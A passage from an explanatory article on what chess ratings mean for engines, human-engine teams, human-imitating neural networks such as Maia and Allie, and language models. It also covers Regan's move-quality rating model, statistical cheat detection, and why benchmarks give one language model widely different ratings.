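With all moves included, the teams lead the engines of their time by 121 points, plus or minus about 41 when the two error ranges are combined. Without the late moves, the lead is 56 points, plus or minus about 43. The teams probably still played better moves, but more than half of their apparent advantage came from the late part of the engines' games.

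The cutoff removed about 30 moves per game from the engines and fewer than 6 from the teams. If ratings averaged over moves, the engines' moves after move 60 would have a rating of about 2780, about 270 points below their earlier moves. The 2985 rating therefore combines two different levels of play.

One possible cause is the time limit. The engines had an average of three minutes per move up to move 60, then 20 minutes for the rest of the game plus 10 seconds per move. But the cutoff removed about 32 moves per game from the 2013 engines and raised their rating by only 13 points, so the weak late play was specific to the older programs or the conditions of their matches.

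The older engines' rating rose by 71 points when the researchers changed which moves to count, though its error range was about 31 points either way. That range accounts for chance variation in the moves of one sample but not for the choice of sample, which matters more when a player's quality of play changes during the game.

The 56-point lead also does not measure how much people improved the engines' play. The teams could run several programs, while each engine in the comparison matches used one processor core. Many teams also used an earlier version of Rybka, and Rybka 3, which was the judge, may have favoured moves that the related program suggested. The two groups also reached different positions. Regan uses a fixed set of positions to correct for this, but the correction is only as good as the model's description of non-human players.

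By 2013, engines playing alone had a rating of 3096, nearly the same as the earlier teams' 3112, and the ranges overlapped widely. Regan and colleagues also took a preliminary look at a 2014 freestyle tournament. People again made the games more forcing, but this time they did not seem to raise the quality of play above that of the engines alone.

All of these ratings are far above the human range of 2200 to 2700 to which Regan fitted his conversion line. At the depth used, Rybka was also weaker than the players whose moves it evaluated, so where it disagreed with them, it may have been wrong. Replying to a reader of his 2024 article, Regan wrote that the model loses resolution above 2600 and that noise probably dominates above 3100. The teams' ratings are just above 3100.

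Even the estimated rating of perfect play depends on the correction for human errors. In *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan estimated it at no more than 3200 from raw losses and at nearly 3400 from scaled ones. Komodo and Stockfish had published ratings of 3337 and 3354 at the time, so the raw estimate put both programs above perfect play. The 2018 update of a talk by Regan (2016), *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess*, lists Stockfish at about 3447 and suggests that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing itself, might exceed 3500. Regan notes in the slides that this would be higher than his own estimates for perfect play.

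The table can therefore support a cautious comparison between groups with the same judge and cutoff. It gives little reason to expect a program rated 3056 to score against people as the Elo formula predicts.

### Relative value or calculated risk

Regan favours one of the two main explanations for why people lose more value in unbalanced positions, which is that they perceive value in relative terms. His scaling formula is based on this idea. He compares it to the finding that shoppers say they would cross town to save $10 on a $20 radio but not on a $1,000 television. In chess, a loss of 0.2 pawns may seem important in a level game but trivial to a player who is three pawns ahead.

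Stedile argued in a 2013 Princeton student paper that the pattern could be rational. An error matters less when the game is already one-sided, so players can take more risk. An engine counts a risky move as an error even if the human opponent would probably miss the refutation.

Regan and colleagues tested this with games between players at least 150 rating points apart. That advantage is worth about one pawn on Stockfish's scale, so the stronger player has roughly even chances when a pawn behind. If players adjusted their risks to their expected score, the stronger player should be most careful at an evaluation of about −1 and the weaker one at about +1. But both groups made their smallest average errors at zero.

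The result favours relative perception, although the researchers call it only a partial test. They had little data on players who were behind in such games. Players might also follow a rule such as "be careful when the position is level" without considering their opponent's rating. Following such a rule would be a form of risk-taking and would keep the smallest errors at zero.

Another possibility is that unbalanced positions are more tactical, and engines outclass people most in tactics. Regan accepted that this could be part of the explanation, but objected that the errors rise in a straight line starting from zero, not just when one side is well ahead. In *Sliding-Scale Problems*, Regan (2018) also tried replacing his scaling with differences in expected score. He then had to choose whose expected score to use, since an extra pawn is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one. An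 engine's curve would be "inhuman", and using the player's own curve would require knowing the rating that the method is supposed to estimate.

### The jump at exactly zero

Regan later found, in *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* (2016), that some of the pattern in human errors comes from the engine used to evaluate them. He analysed 1.15 million positions from 18,702 games between evenly matched players and counted any move that lost at least 1.5 pawns as a blunder. Players whose position was a tiny fraction of a pawn better than equal blundered less than half as often as those whose position was a tiny fraction worse.

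Among players rated 2600 or higher, large errors were about six times as common below equality as above it, according to both Stockfish 7 and Komodo 9.3. The effect was largest for the strongest players and the deepest searches, even though no person can reliably tell an evaluation of +0.05 from one of −0.05.

Regan's explanation is that engines give a value of exactly 0.00 to the many complicated positions where both sides must repeat moves or lose something. If a player at +0.05 makes a poor move, the engine often finds that the game now leads to a repetition, so it records a loss of only 0.05. A player who starts at zero or below is not protected in this way, and a similar mistake may count as a loss of two pawns.

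One reader suggested that the player who is behind may be having a bad day and therefore making more mistakes. This probably contributes, but it should produce a gradual change rather than a sudden jump at zero. Regan's explanation can be tested in games that forbid repetition or rarely end in draws, where the jump should be absent. When another reader asked whether engines show the same jump, Regan replied that they blunder so seldom that it may be hard to collect enough data.

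Regan then changed his scaling formula to treat positions valued at or below zero differently from those valued above it. The values that newer engines assign still don't describe what a position is like for people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) found that some positions engines assess as equal consistently give uneven results in human games.

### Detecting an engine behind a person's moves

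Cheating detection uses the model in reverse. *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess* (Regan, 2014) describes a test that starts with the player's official rating and uses the s and c typical of people at that level. The model then predicts how many of the engine's top moves an honest player would find in the same positions, and how much value they would lose.

Regan advises FIDE on cheating cases. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula for the test that counts matching moves. If r is the predicted chance of choosing the engine's top move in each position, then:

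z = (actual matches − sum of r) / √(sum of r(1 − r))

A result of about 4 is grounds for suspecting cheating. Chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 30,000 tests. The threshold has to be strict because so many honest people play.

Regan's slides include Paul Morphy's casual games in Paris in 1858, long before computers. In an initial screening, Morphy matched the engine on 82 of 121 moves (67.8%). For a player rated 2350 in those positions, the model predicts about 72 matches (almost 60%), with a standard deviation of about 5.4. Morphy's z-score is therefore only about 1.8, and he had fewer matches in a fuller analysis.

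The test detects play that is too good for the player's rating, whether or not the errors look like an engine's. In his slides, Regan treats "cognitive style" as a separate question and asks how much it would add to the evidence. One promising sign is how a player handles high-swing moves, which look worse at first than they are. People play less accurately on these moves, while engines are largely unaffected, so a player whose accuracy did not fall on them would be unusual at any human rating.

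The choice of reference engine complicates the test. Regan reports that engines agree with each other on only 70-something per cent of positions from human games, while the best people match an engine about 58 per cent of the time. Someone who copied every move from one engine could match another on only three moves in four. A model that ignores the jump at zero would also predict too many large errors for players who are often slightly ahead, which could make honest players look suspiciously accurate.

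Turk and Polson point out another weakness in the test. Because it adds up all the positions, a player could consult an engine only in the hardest ones, then play badly enough in easy ones to keep the totals normal. Their alternative looks at the order of events, because honest players usually become less accurate when positions get complicated. In simulations of up to 60 games, it caught 98% of heavily assisted players, 46% of moderately assisted ones, and almost none of those who had only a little help. It flagged none of 400 honest players. They wrote the rules for both the honest and the assisted simulated players, so these figures may not carry over to real games.

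### Newer engines

The ratings in the table apply only to the engines in the 2014 comparison, which date from about 2013 or earlier. Today's engines are much stronger. They probably still show no penalty for having the move, since stronger engines should blunder even less, but this is an inference. When a reader asked in 2024 for error curves for engines, Regan pointed to the 2014 paper and called the question a good topic for further work.

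A better test would compare people and engines of equal strength. In 2014 the engines were several hundred points stronger than nearly all the people, so some of the differences could be due to skill. Among people, the error ratios and the penalty for being the side to move varied little with rating, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) explains that Stockfish weakens its play by evaluating several moves at a shallow depth, then adding a random bias that can favour a worse one. Because people don't make errors this way, the study treats Stockfish's reduced "Elo" settings as labels for stronger and weaker versions, not as human ratings.

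*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) is the closest thing to a retest of the preference for forcing positions. It compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero from 2019 to 2024, measuring "tension", which is high when many pieces attack and defend one another. People resolved the tension sooner and exchanged more pieces, while the engines kept complicated positions for longer. This fits the 2014 result, although tension is not the same as the number of reasonable moves. Tension also increases with rating among people and with search depth in Stockfish, so the study could not fully separate artificial style from playing strength.

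Human play can change as well. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that professional Go players have kept more tension on the board since 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated a top professional. Their games have become more like those of engines. If chess players have changed similarly, a model fitted to games from 2006–2009 may no longer describe even people accurately.

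*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2023) put people and more recent engines on another human-normed scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like an IQ test. The scale combines game results with the size of the player's mistakes. Stockfish averaged 172. The leading engines had negative total losses, meaning they outplayed the engines used to evaluate their moves.

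Lower on the scale, the grandmaster Bent Larsen and an engine called Clarity 2.0.0 both scored 140, but Larsen's mistakes lowered his expected results by an average of 1.23 points per game, where a win is worth 1 point. That is more than four times the 0.28 points per game that Clarity lost. Larsen was playing other grandmasters, while Clarity faced engines that could exploit much smaller errors.

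## Chess programs trained to make human mistakes

A program's rating of 1500 means the same as a person's only if the program makes the same kinds of mistakes as people rated 1500, about as often, and gets similar results. Developers usually make computer opponents for ordinary players by weakening a strong engine, which reproduces only the results. *Improving in chess is hard* (2025), a blog post by a developer of chess software, describes a heavily restricted Stockfish that will mostly "still play like a god" but occasionally overlooks an easy tactic. Chessiverse, a company that offers computer opponents, says on its page *Bots 3.0* that players complain most often about a bot that plays very well and then suddenly blunders its queen.

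Since 2020, several groups have instead trained neural networks on human games so that the networks learn people's mistakes along with their good moves.

### Predicting moves in each rating band

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) first tested how closely the weakened engines' moves matched those of human players. They took Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, for nine bands from 1100 to 1900, and measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which an engine chose the move that the person had played. They left out the first ten half-moves of each game and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

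Versions of Stockfish that searched between 1 and 15 half-moves ahead matched 33–41% of the human players' moves. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches best predicted the moves of players of almost every rating. Limiting the search therefore made Stockfish weaker without making it play like a weak human. The strongest version of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of moves. A weaker version matched 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

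The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns to predict the next move in human games. They trained nine models, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. A Maia model takes the current position and the previous 12 half-moves and gives a probability for every move. It doesn't search ahead, because adding a search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

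Each Maia model was most accurate on players rated close to those in its training games, with peak accuracies between 50.8% and 52.9%. The least accurate pairing, the 1900 model predicting 1100-rated players, still matched 46% of moves, as many as the best version of Leela. In a text reproduced in the forum thread *Maia public website*, the developers concluded that there is an "1100-rated style". They had considered it possible that everyone plays the same good moves and weaker players only make random blunders more often. In that case, the best guess for every rating band would be the same good move, and every model would do best on the strongest players, as Stockfish did.

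However, the differences between rating bands are modest. The two least similar Maia models in the comparison still chose the same move in 65% of positions.

A network trained on human games, unlike Regan's IPR model, can assign a higher probability to a tempting mistake than to the best move. Maia models matched people's moves more often than Leela did at almost every size of error, including blunders. Researchers have since used Maia models as anchors for rating language models at chess.

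### From nine models to one

Maia's successors take the players' ratings as an input, so a single network covers the whole range of skill. They differ mainly in size and in their other inputs.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) developed Maia-3 in *Chessformer*. The model represents the board as 64 squares, also takes in the seven previous positions, and has 79 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, and sampled the games so that all skill levels counted equally. On a standard set of 884,049 positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models.

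Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million games to predict each move, how long a person would think about it, and who would win. It matched the human move in 55.7% of the same 884,049 positions. Its successor, Allie 2.0, has 5.6 billion parameters and, according to the project's documentation, *Allie the Chess Bot*, supports all time limits.

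Otter is much smaller, at 15.3 million parameters. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, gave it the last 20 moves and the time remaining, and trained it on 117 million of the slower "rapid" games on Lichess. It matched 55.2% of the players' moves in a separate test on rapid games, while a version without the earlier moves or the clock matched 47.6%. Accuracy was lowest, at 49.5%, for players rated below 1100, who vary more in what they play, and peaked at 57.4% for players rated 1900–1999.

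The developer who described the restricted Stockfish also built Chessbook-1, which serves as the opponent in training games on a chess-study site. It has 199 million parameters and uses earlier moves and both players' clocks as input. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) compared it with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0 on 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, after the period covered by all three programs' training data. All three matched 57–58% of the human players' moves, while a Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched 24–40%.

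No program could reach 100%, because even the same person may choose differently in the same position on another day.

### The most common move is too good

A program can do very well on move matching and still play above the rating it imitates. Suppose that in some position 60% of players rated 1200 choose the best move, 30% choose another sound move and 10% blunder. A program that always plays the most common move matches 60% of these players, the highest accuracy possible. If every position were like this, the players would blunder about four times in 40 moves and the program would never blunder.

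A program can instead sample, playing each move with its predicted probability. It then blunders 10% of the time, as people do, but matches any one person's move only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). By the usual measure, it therefore scores lower than the program that never errs. *UniMaia* (2026), a study of chess models that take written instructions, also reports the average probability that a model gives to the human move, which credits a model for spreading its predictions realistically.

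Kumar S found that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders. Kumar S attributes this to blunders being rare and so having little weight in training, so the model tends to predict sensible moves even where the player made a serious error. Kumar S regards this as a limitation of all earlier human-like chess models too.

That explanation is convincing for a program that always plays its top prediction, but less so for one that samples from its predicted probabilities. Otter's training penalises wrong probabilities, so a model that gives a 5% probability to a blunder people make 10% of the time could improve its training score by raising that probability. With enough data and the right inputs, the predicted probabilities should approach the real frequencies, even for rare moves.

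Small errors in those probabilities still have large effects on strength. Marcus gives an example in the opposite direction, in which a model that assigns 95% probability to the right move and 5% to strange blunders would blunder about twice in a 40-move game. It would match moves extremely well but lose to any competent opponent.

### Matching moves and matching strength

In the October 2026 comparison, Marcus graded the three programs from 0 to 100 on several abilities. The table shows two of those grades and each program's accuracy on blitz moves.

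| Program | Blitz moves matched | Grade for matching strength | Grade for play in time scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allie 2.0 | 57.5% | 48 | 99 |
| Maia-3 | 57.3% | 56 | 57 |
| Chessbook-1 | 57.3% | 81 | 84 |

The programs predicted moves almost equally well but differed widely in how well they played at the right strength. Marcus reports that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings and that Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the scale.

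Marcus built Chessbook-1 and also designed the grades, so someone else needs to confirm its lead in matching strength. The tie on move prediction is more credible because it gives Chessbook-1 no advantage. It also makes the strength results interesting, because if the differences in strength are even roughly right, no one could have found them by measuring move-matching accuracy.

The original Allie provides independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of it, along with Maia, in 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people. The best version differed from its opponents' strength by 49 rating points on average. With a gap of that size, the weaker side is expected to score 43%, so the two sides were closely matched.

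This version of Allie searched ahead, and searched longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. A version that only sampled from the predicted moves matched its opponents' strength much less well, particularly against players rated 2500. Yet on the standard test positions, the search raised how often Allie matched human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

If a program performs at its rated strength against people, that is good evidence that the rating will predict its further results against people. Ratings based on games against other opponents may not transfer. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess model that follows written instructions about style, rated human-like programs by their games against weakened versions of Stockfish. Otter received 2021 and one of the paper's own models received 1890. By the Elo formula, the lower-rated model should have scored 32% against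 Otter, but it won their match with more than 56%.

According to the developers, the weakened Stockfish plays strong moves and inserts deliberate mistakes, so the ratings measured how well each program handled that one unusual opponent. When they calculated ratings from all the games together, their own model moved ahead of Otter. The rating formula failed here, even though both programs had learned from human games, because the Stockfish anchor did not make mistakes the way a person does.

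### Too weak with time, too strong without it

Time pressure shows how a program can have about the right average strength but the wrong pattern of errors. Developers of chess models often exclude it. Monroe and colleagues discarded every position after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds, and tests of move prediction commonly leave out such positions too.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models on Lichess games, including those with time scrambles. Only one model received the players' clocks, the time limit and the time spent on recent moves. The researchers then sampled moves from both models and compared the losses with those of people in the same positions.

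People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than 5%. The model without a clock played worse than people when they had plenty of time, but in the most severe time trouble it lost 14.9 centipawns less per move than they did. For the model with a clock, the average loss stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout.

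Blunders followed the same pattern. When human players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, compared with 11.4% for the model given clock readings and 9.5% for the model without them. To check that the clock readings were responsible, Dziwniel and Lu gave the first model the same positions with readings from an unhurried game, and its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

These results also suggest that imitation doesn't always leave out blunders. When a model sampled its moves and had the relevant information, its blunder rate was very close to the human rate. It may not blunder in the same positions or make the same blunders, but the similar rate makes its average strength a better guide to its play under pressure.

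The improvement was small when measured by move-matching accuracy, which rose by only 0.73 percentage points overall, and by 2.45 points in severe time trouble, after the clock was added.

### How uniform human errors are

All these programs assume that people with a given rating make a definite pattern of errors that a program can imitate. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, helps show how far this assumption holds. The study uses endgames with at most six pieces on the board. These positions have been solved, so the researchers could identify blunders without relying on an engine's judgement. The data include 24.6 million decisions from an internet chess server and 880,000 from tournaments between strong players.

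They measured the difficulty of a position by its blunder potential, β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. A player who moved at random would blunder with probability β. In the study's model, where c measures how strongly players prefer sound moves to blunders, the blunder rate is:

β / (c − (c − 1)β)

With c = 15, the value for the internet players, this gives a blunder rate of 2.8% when β is 0.3 and 37.5% when β is 0.9. With c = 100, the value for the tournament players, the rates are 0.4% and 8.3%. Strong players in dangerous positions should therefore blunder more often than weaker players in safe ones. In the actual games, players rated 2700 did blunder more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3.

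At every level of blunder potential, the blunder rate fell by a similar proportion as ratings rose, which supports the usual reading of a human rating. But an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the blunder rate more than a 600-point difference in rating lowered it, at least among internet players rated 1200 to 1800. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time available.

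In games with three minutes per player, blunder rates changed little until about 10 seconds remained, when they ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on the players' ratings. As the time left approached zero, the rates converged at about 11% for everyone, so ratings predict very little about how often a person will blunder in the final moments of a fast game.

Some positions occurred thousands of times, so the researchers could compare players of different ratings on the same decision. Stronger players usually blundered less, but in several common positions rating made no difference, and in several others stronger players blundered more.

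The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the reversed cases. The stronger players had a forced win, so they were not giving something up for a later advantage. They were also not just moving too fast, since the pattern remained among moves that took longer than the median time and were made with at least 10 seconds left. Perhaps players learn a rule that usually helps before they learn its exceptions, much as children who already say "spoke" may switch to "speaked" for a while.

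These endgames are a small part of chess, and most of the data come from very fast games. But they show that failing where weaker players succeed is not by itself a sign of non-human play. An accurate imitation of an 1800-rated player would have to get some positions wrong that an imitation of a 1200-rated player gets right.

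## Language models at chess: one model, very different ratings

Chess engines and programs like Maia choose only among legal moves. A general-purpose language model writes its move as text, which may describe an illegal move or no move at all. People rarely do this in rated games, so chess ratings have no established way of counting it. Benchmarks for language models differ in how they penalize it, and in the opponents and prompts they use. Partly for these reasons, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, has a rating of 1149 in one test and 2201 in another.

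### The choices behind a rating of 758

In *LLM CHESS*, the model always plays Black. The test program opens a new conversation for every move, with no record of earlier moves. The model can get the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move, and it must name the action in the required form. It forfeits the game after three invalid replies on a single move, or after ten turns of conversation without a move. The game is a draw after 100 moves by each side.

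The first opponent picks its moves at random. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, won 45.4% of their games against it and lost 24.4% by failing to follow the instructions. Other models won 0.7% and lost 71.9% that way. The random player never checkmated a reasoning model and checkmated the other models in 2.8% of games, so nearly all the losses came from failures to follow the instructions. These averages exclude 35 models that lost every game through invalid replies or endless requests for information.

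The researchers also counted blunders, which they define as moves that reduce the winning chances on Lichess's curve by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. The reasoning model o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at its low reasoning setting and 4.2% at medium. These rates come from games against a random opponent, which constantly gives away pieces, so the positions seldom arise between people.

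The best models then played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable levels. The researchers treat the weakest level as rated 250 on the scale of the website Chess.com and add 125 points for each further level. They find the rating at which the formula predicts the model's total score, then add 35 points to offset the disadvantage of playing Black. OpenAI's o3, at its low setting, got the highest rating, 758. The average Chess.com user is rated 611.

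The results vary oddly between levels, which the single figure doesn't show. The table gives the same calculation for each level separately, rounded to the nearest 10 points.

| Dragon's rating | Score of o3 (low) | Rating implied | Score of Grok 3 Mini (high) | Rating implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82% | 550 | 52% | 300 |
| 375 | 73% | 580 | 49% | 400 |
| 500 | 76% | 730 | 41% | 470 |
| 625 | 68% | 790 | 38% | 580 |
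| 750 | 72% | 950 | 25% | 590 |
| 1375 | 3% | 810 | – | – |

A player who scores 82% against an opponent rated 250 should score about 20% against one rated 750, but o3 scored 72%. With about 33 games per level, each implied rating has a standard error of 60 to 80 points in the first five rows. The 400-point difference between the first and fifth rows is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

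Dragon's lower levels may differ by much less than the official 125 points when they play language models. The models may also fail to checkmate weak opponents by move 100, in which case the game counts as a draw even if the model is winning. Even against the random player, o3 (low) drew 10% of its games. Whatever the cause, o3's rating would have been near 550 if the benchmark had used only Dragon's weakest level, and near 950 if it had used only the fifth.

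Failures to answer in time create a similar problem. At its high setting, o4-mini scored 61% in the 27 games it completed against the weakest level, but it exceeded the ten-minute limit for a reply in another six. Counting those six games as losses, as the benchmark's rules state, reduces its score to 50% and its rating by about 80 points.

### What an illegal move costs

A rare, non-human error can give one player several ratings. Suppose a language model plays like a person rated 1500, except that it makes an illegal move on 0.5% of its turns, and each one forfeits the game. In a 40-move game, the chance of at least one illegal move is 1 − 0.995^40, or 18%. The model therefore scores only 82% of the points it otherwise would. Putting this lower score into the Elo formula gives the rating that a benchmark would report.

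| Opponent's rating | Score without illegal moves | Score with forfeits | Estimated rating | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 90.9% | 74.4% | 1285 | 215 |
| 1500 | 50.0% | 40.9% | 1436 | 64 |
| 1900 | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1462 | 38 |

Forfeits lower the model's score most against weak opponents, because it would have won most of those games, whereas it would usually have lost to a much stronger opponent anyway. Forfeits also cap the model's score at 82%, so its estimated rating can't be more than about 260 points above its opponents', however well it plays in the games it doesn't forfeit.

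A person rated 1500 would get about the same rating against all three sets of opponents. Each of the model's three ratings correctly summarises some of its results, but none can be used to predict the others.

The calculation assumes that every game lasts 40 moves, that the risk is the same on every turn, and that the opponent makes no illegal moves. Games against weak opponents may be shorter. If they lasted 25 moves, the model would forfeit 12% of them, and the loss against opponents rated 1100 would be about 157 points instead of 215.

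The penalty for illegal moves makes an even larger difference. Under FIDE's rules, a player forfeits the game only on their second illegal move. A model that makes illegal moves on 0.5% of its turns would make two or more in only 1.7% of 40-move games. Its estimated rating against equal opponents would fall by about 6 points, compared with 64 if the first illegal move forfeited the game.

This matters for the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the public ranking that has continued the project since the paper. The leaderboard combines games against the random player with games against Dragon, but some models have played only the random player, whose rating the researchers estimated at −122. A single draw in 30 games would limit such a model's rating to about 600, however well it played in the other 29.

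### Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 and 2201

Gemini's lower rating comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of results from the benchmark of the same name. The summary lists Claude, an Anthropic language model, as its author. It does not describe the opponents or the prompt, so it is weak evidence about what the rating means. The higher rating comes from *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen. These Princeton University researchers tested Gemini to compare it with QUEEN, their own chess-playing model.

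The table compares the two protocols with the one in LLM CHESS.

| | *LLM CHESS* | *ChessBench* summary | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not in the 2025 paper | 1149 | 2201 |
| Rating scale | Chess.com | Its own | Lichess |
| Engine opponents | Dragon, rated 250–1375 | Not given | Eight engines, rated 1978–2865 |
| Rated games per model | 33 to 197 | Not given | 32, from two set openings |
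| Information about the game | Board on request, no earlier moves | Not given | Current and earlier positions |
| List of legal moves | On request | Given in one reported experiment | Not given to the model |
| Illegal move | Third invalid reply on a turn forfeits | Forfeits | No rule stated |
| Reasoning setting | Low to high | Not given | High |

Against a person rated 1500 on the same scale, Gemini should score 98% going by its rating of 2201, but 12% going by its rating of 1149.

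Forfeits alone could explain the difference between 2201 and 1149 only if Gemini's opponents were rated about 900 or lower. *ChessBench* measures "coherence" by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without any illegal move. Gemini's coherence was 0.81, and neither share can be above 1, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. A player rated 2201 that forfeited 19% of its games would still score about 81% against opponents rated 1149, for an estimated rating of about 1400.

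The summary attributes the low ratings to illegal moves, but its own rankings don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 had the best coherence, 0.915, but was rated 1029, 120 points below Gemini, so something other than legality must explain the gap between them.

Several other differences could each be worth a hundred points or more:

- **Reasoning.** Against Dragon's weakest level, o4-mini scored 30% at its low setting and 54% at medium. By the Elo formula, that is a difference of about 170 points for the same model under the same rules.
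- **The scale.** Bhaskar and colleagues give the median FIDE Master a Lichess blitz rating of 2470, although FIDE awards the title at 2300. Lichess ratings therefore seem to be higher than FIDE ratings at this level, perhaps by 100 or 200 points. How ChessBench's scale relates to either is unclear.
- **Chance.** With 32 games against those eight opponents, a rating of 2201 has a 95% range of roughly 175 points on either side. A score of about 10 points out of 32 would produce it.
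- **The opponents' style.** Half of the eight engines are versions of Stockfish that examine very few positions, and the others are neural networks. A program's rating against such opponents may not transfer to others, as happened with the human-like programs in CHSM8.

The prompt may also affect how well a model plays. In an experiment in *LLM CHESS*, adding the earlier moves to the prompt cut the blunder rate of o4-mini (low) from 11.2% to 1.6%. Its score against the random player rose only from 73% to 77%, so fewer blunders do not guarantee a much better result.

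Together, these differences could plausibly explain the 1,052-point gap, but nobody has changed them one at a time for Gemini, so it would be wrong to attribute it to illegal moves, the prompt or any other single cause.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had intermediate ratings on two more leaderboards. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported a rating of 1869 on the AI Chess Leaderboard. In another issue, Doroshenko reported 1511 on the LLM Chess leaderboard, where the previous leader, GPT-5, had 1087. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore ranked first among general-purpose models in every one of these comparisons, including the two with the most different ratings, even though its own rating varied widely.

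Ratings can also differ greatly from their human meaning when a pool contains few human-like players. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, a table of benchmark results from September 2025, gives a rating of 1979 to Maia-1100, a network trained to imitate people rated 1100. The other players are language models. Several are rated around 1440, but most of those ratings are based on only four games. It would be badly misleading to read 1440 as the level of a club player, because Maia-1100, which imitates weaker players than that, is rated more than 500 points higher.

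Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a contest in which language models play one another. Such games can show which model is stronger without a human rating scale. Google also writes that the models' reliance on pattern recognition "mirrors human play". The contest's ratings are not evidence that the models make human mistakes, though Google's comparison may fairly describe how they narrow down the options.

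### Illegal moves and the interface

A defender of language models could reply that illegal moves reflect the interface more than skill at chess. People play on a board they can see and touch, while the models in these tests must read the position from text and write their move in a fixed format. A person who had to do the same might also make illegal moves. On this view, a forfeit is weak evidence of how well the model understands chess.

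Some of the evidence supports this. For every 1,000 moves in *LLM CHESS*, models gave about 123 replies that the program could not interpret as any action and tried about 75 illegal moves, so most of the errors were failures of communication. *LLM CHESS* also tested teams that combined reasoning models, which often broke the format, with GPT-4.1 models, which followed it reliably. In one team, DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed replies and another model wrote the final one. This team scored 63% against the random player and never forfeited a game, while DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 32%. The GPT-4.1-mini copies may have contributed some moves, but GPT-4.1-mini won no games when it filled every role.

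The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the interface for a single model. Each score in the table is from 30 games against the random player, with both models at their low setting.

| Interface | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 62% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, so the only action is to move | 97% | 72% |
| Board in compact chess notation, legal moves on request | 95% | 63% |
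| Board in compact chess notation, no list of legal moves | 87% | 37% |

Much of o4-mini's problem was the interface. Writing the position in another notation raised its score from 73% to 95%, although the new notation added almost no information except castling and en passant rights. Putting everything in the prompt had a similar effect. By the Elo formula, the difference between 73% and 97% is about 410 points.

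For Grok 3 Mini, the notation made no difference, and the ten-point improvement from the simpler interface could be due to chance. But its score fell from 63% to 37% when the researchers removed the list of legal moves. Knowing which moves are legal is part of knowing chess, so this drop is hard to attribute to the interface.

Results from tests that supply a list of legal moves need careful interpretation. The list makes the task clearer, but it also does some of the chess for the model, and a person at any rated level would not need it. *ChessBench* reports that giving Claude Opus such a list raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. The improvement shows how much trouble the model had working out legal moves by itself. More than a quarter of its moves were still illegal even though it only had to copy one from the list, which looks like a problem with following instructions.

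The interface thus accounts for a larger share of illegal moves with some models than with others. If a model will be used through the same interface, all its forfeits should count, whatever their cause. Anyone judging how well it plays chess should first test it through several interfaces.

### Ratings from the moves alone

Regan's method could in principle rate a language model without opponents or forfeits affecting the result, since an IPR depends only on the quality of the moves. None of the benchmarks described here reports an IPR for a language model. The closest is Chess Arena, an open platform where anyone can connect a model to play against others. Next to each rating, it lists the average centipawn loss and the numbers of blunders and illegal moves per 100 moves.

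Illegal moves would be a new difficulty in computing an IPR for a language model, because Regan's model divides the probability among the legal moves and an engine has no value for an illegal one. A researcher could leave illegal moves out, but the IPR would then describe only the language model's legal play and would need to be reported with a separate illegal-move rate. Games against a random player would help little, because one side is soon more than three pawns ahead and Regan excludes such positions. The usual caution would also apply if the language model's s and c were far from the human line.

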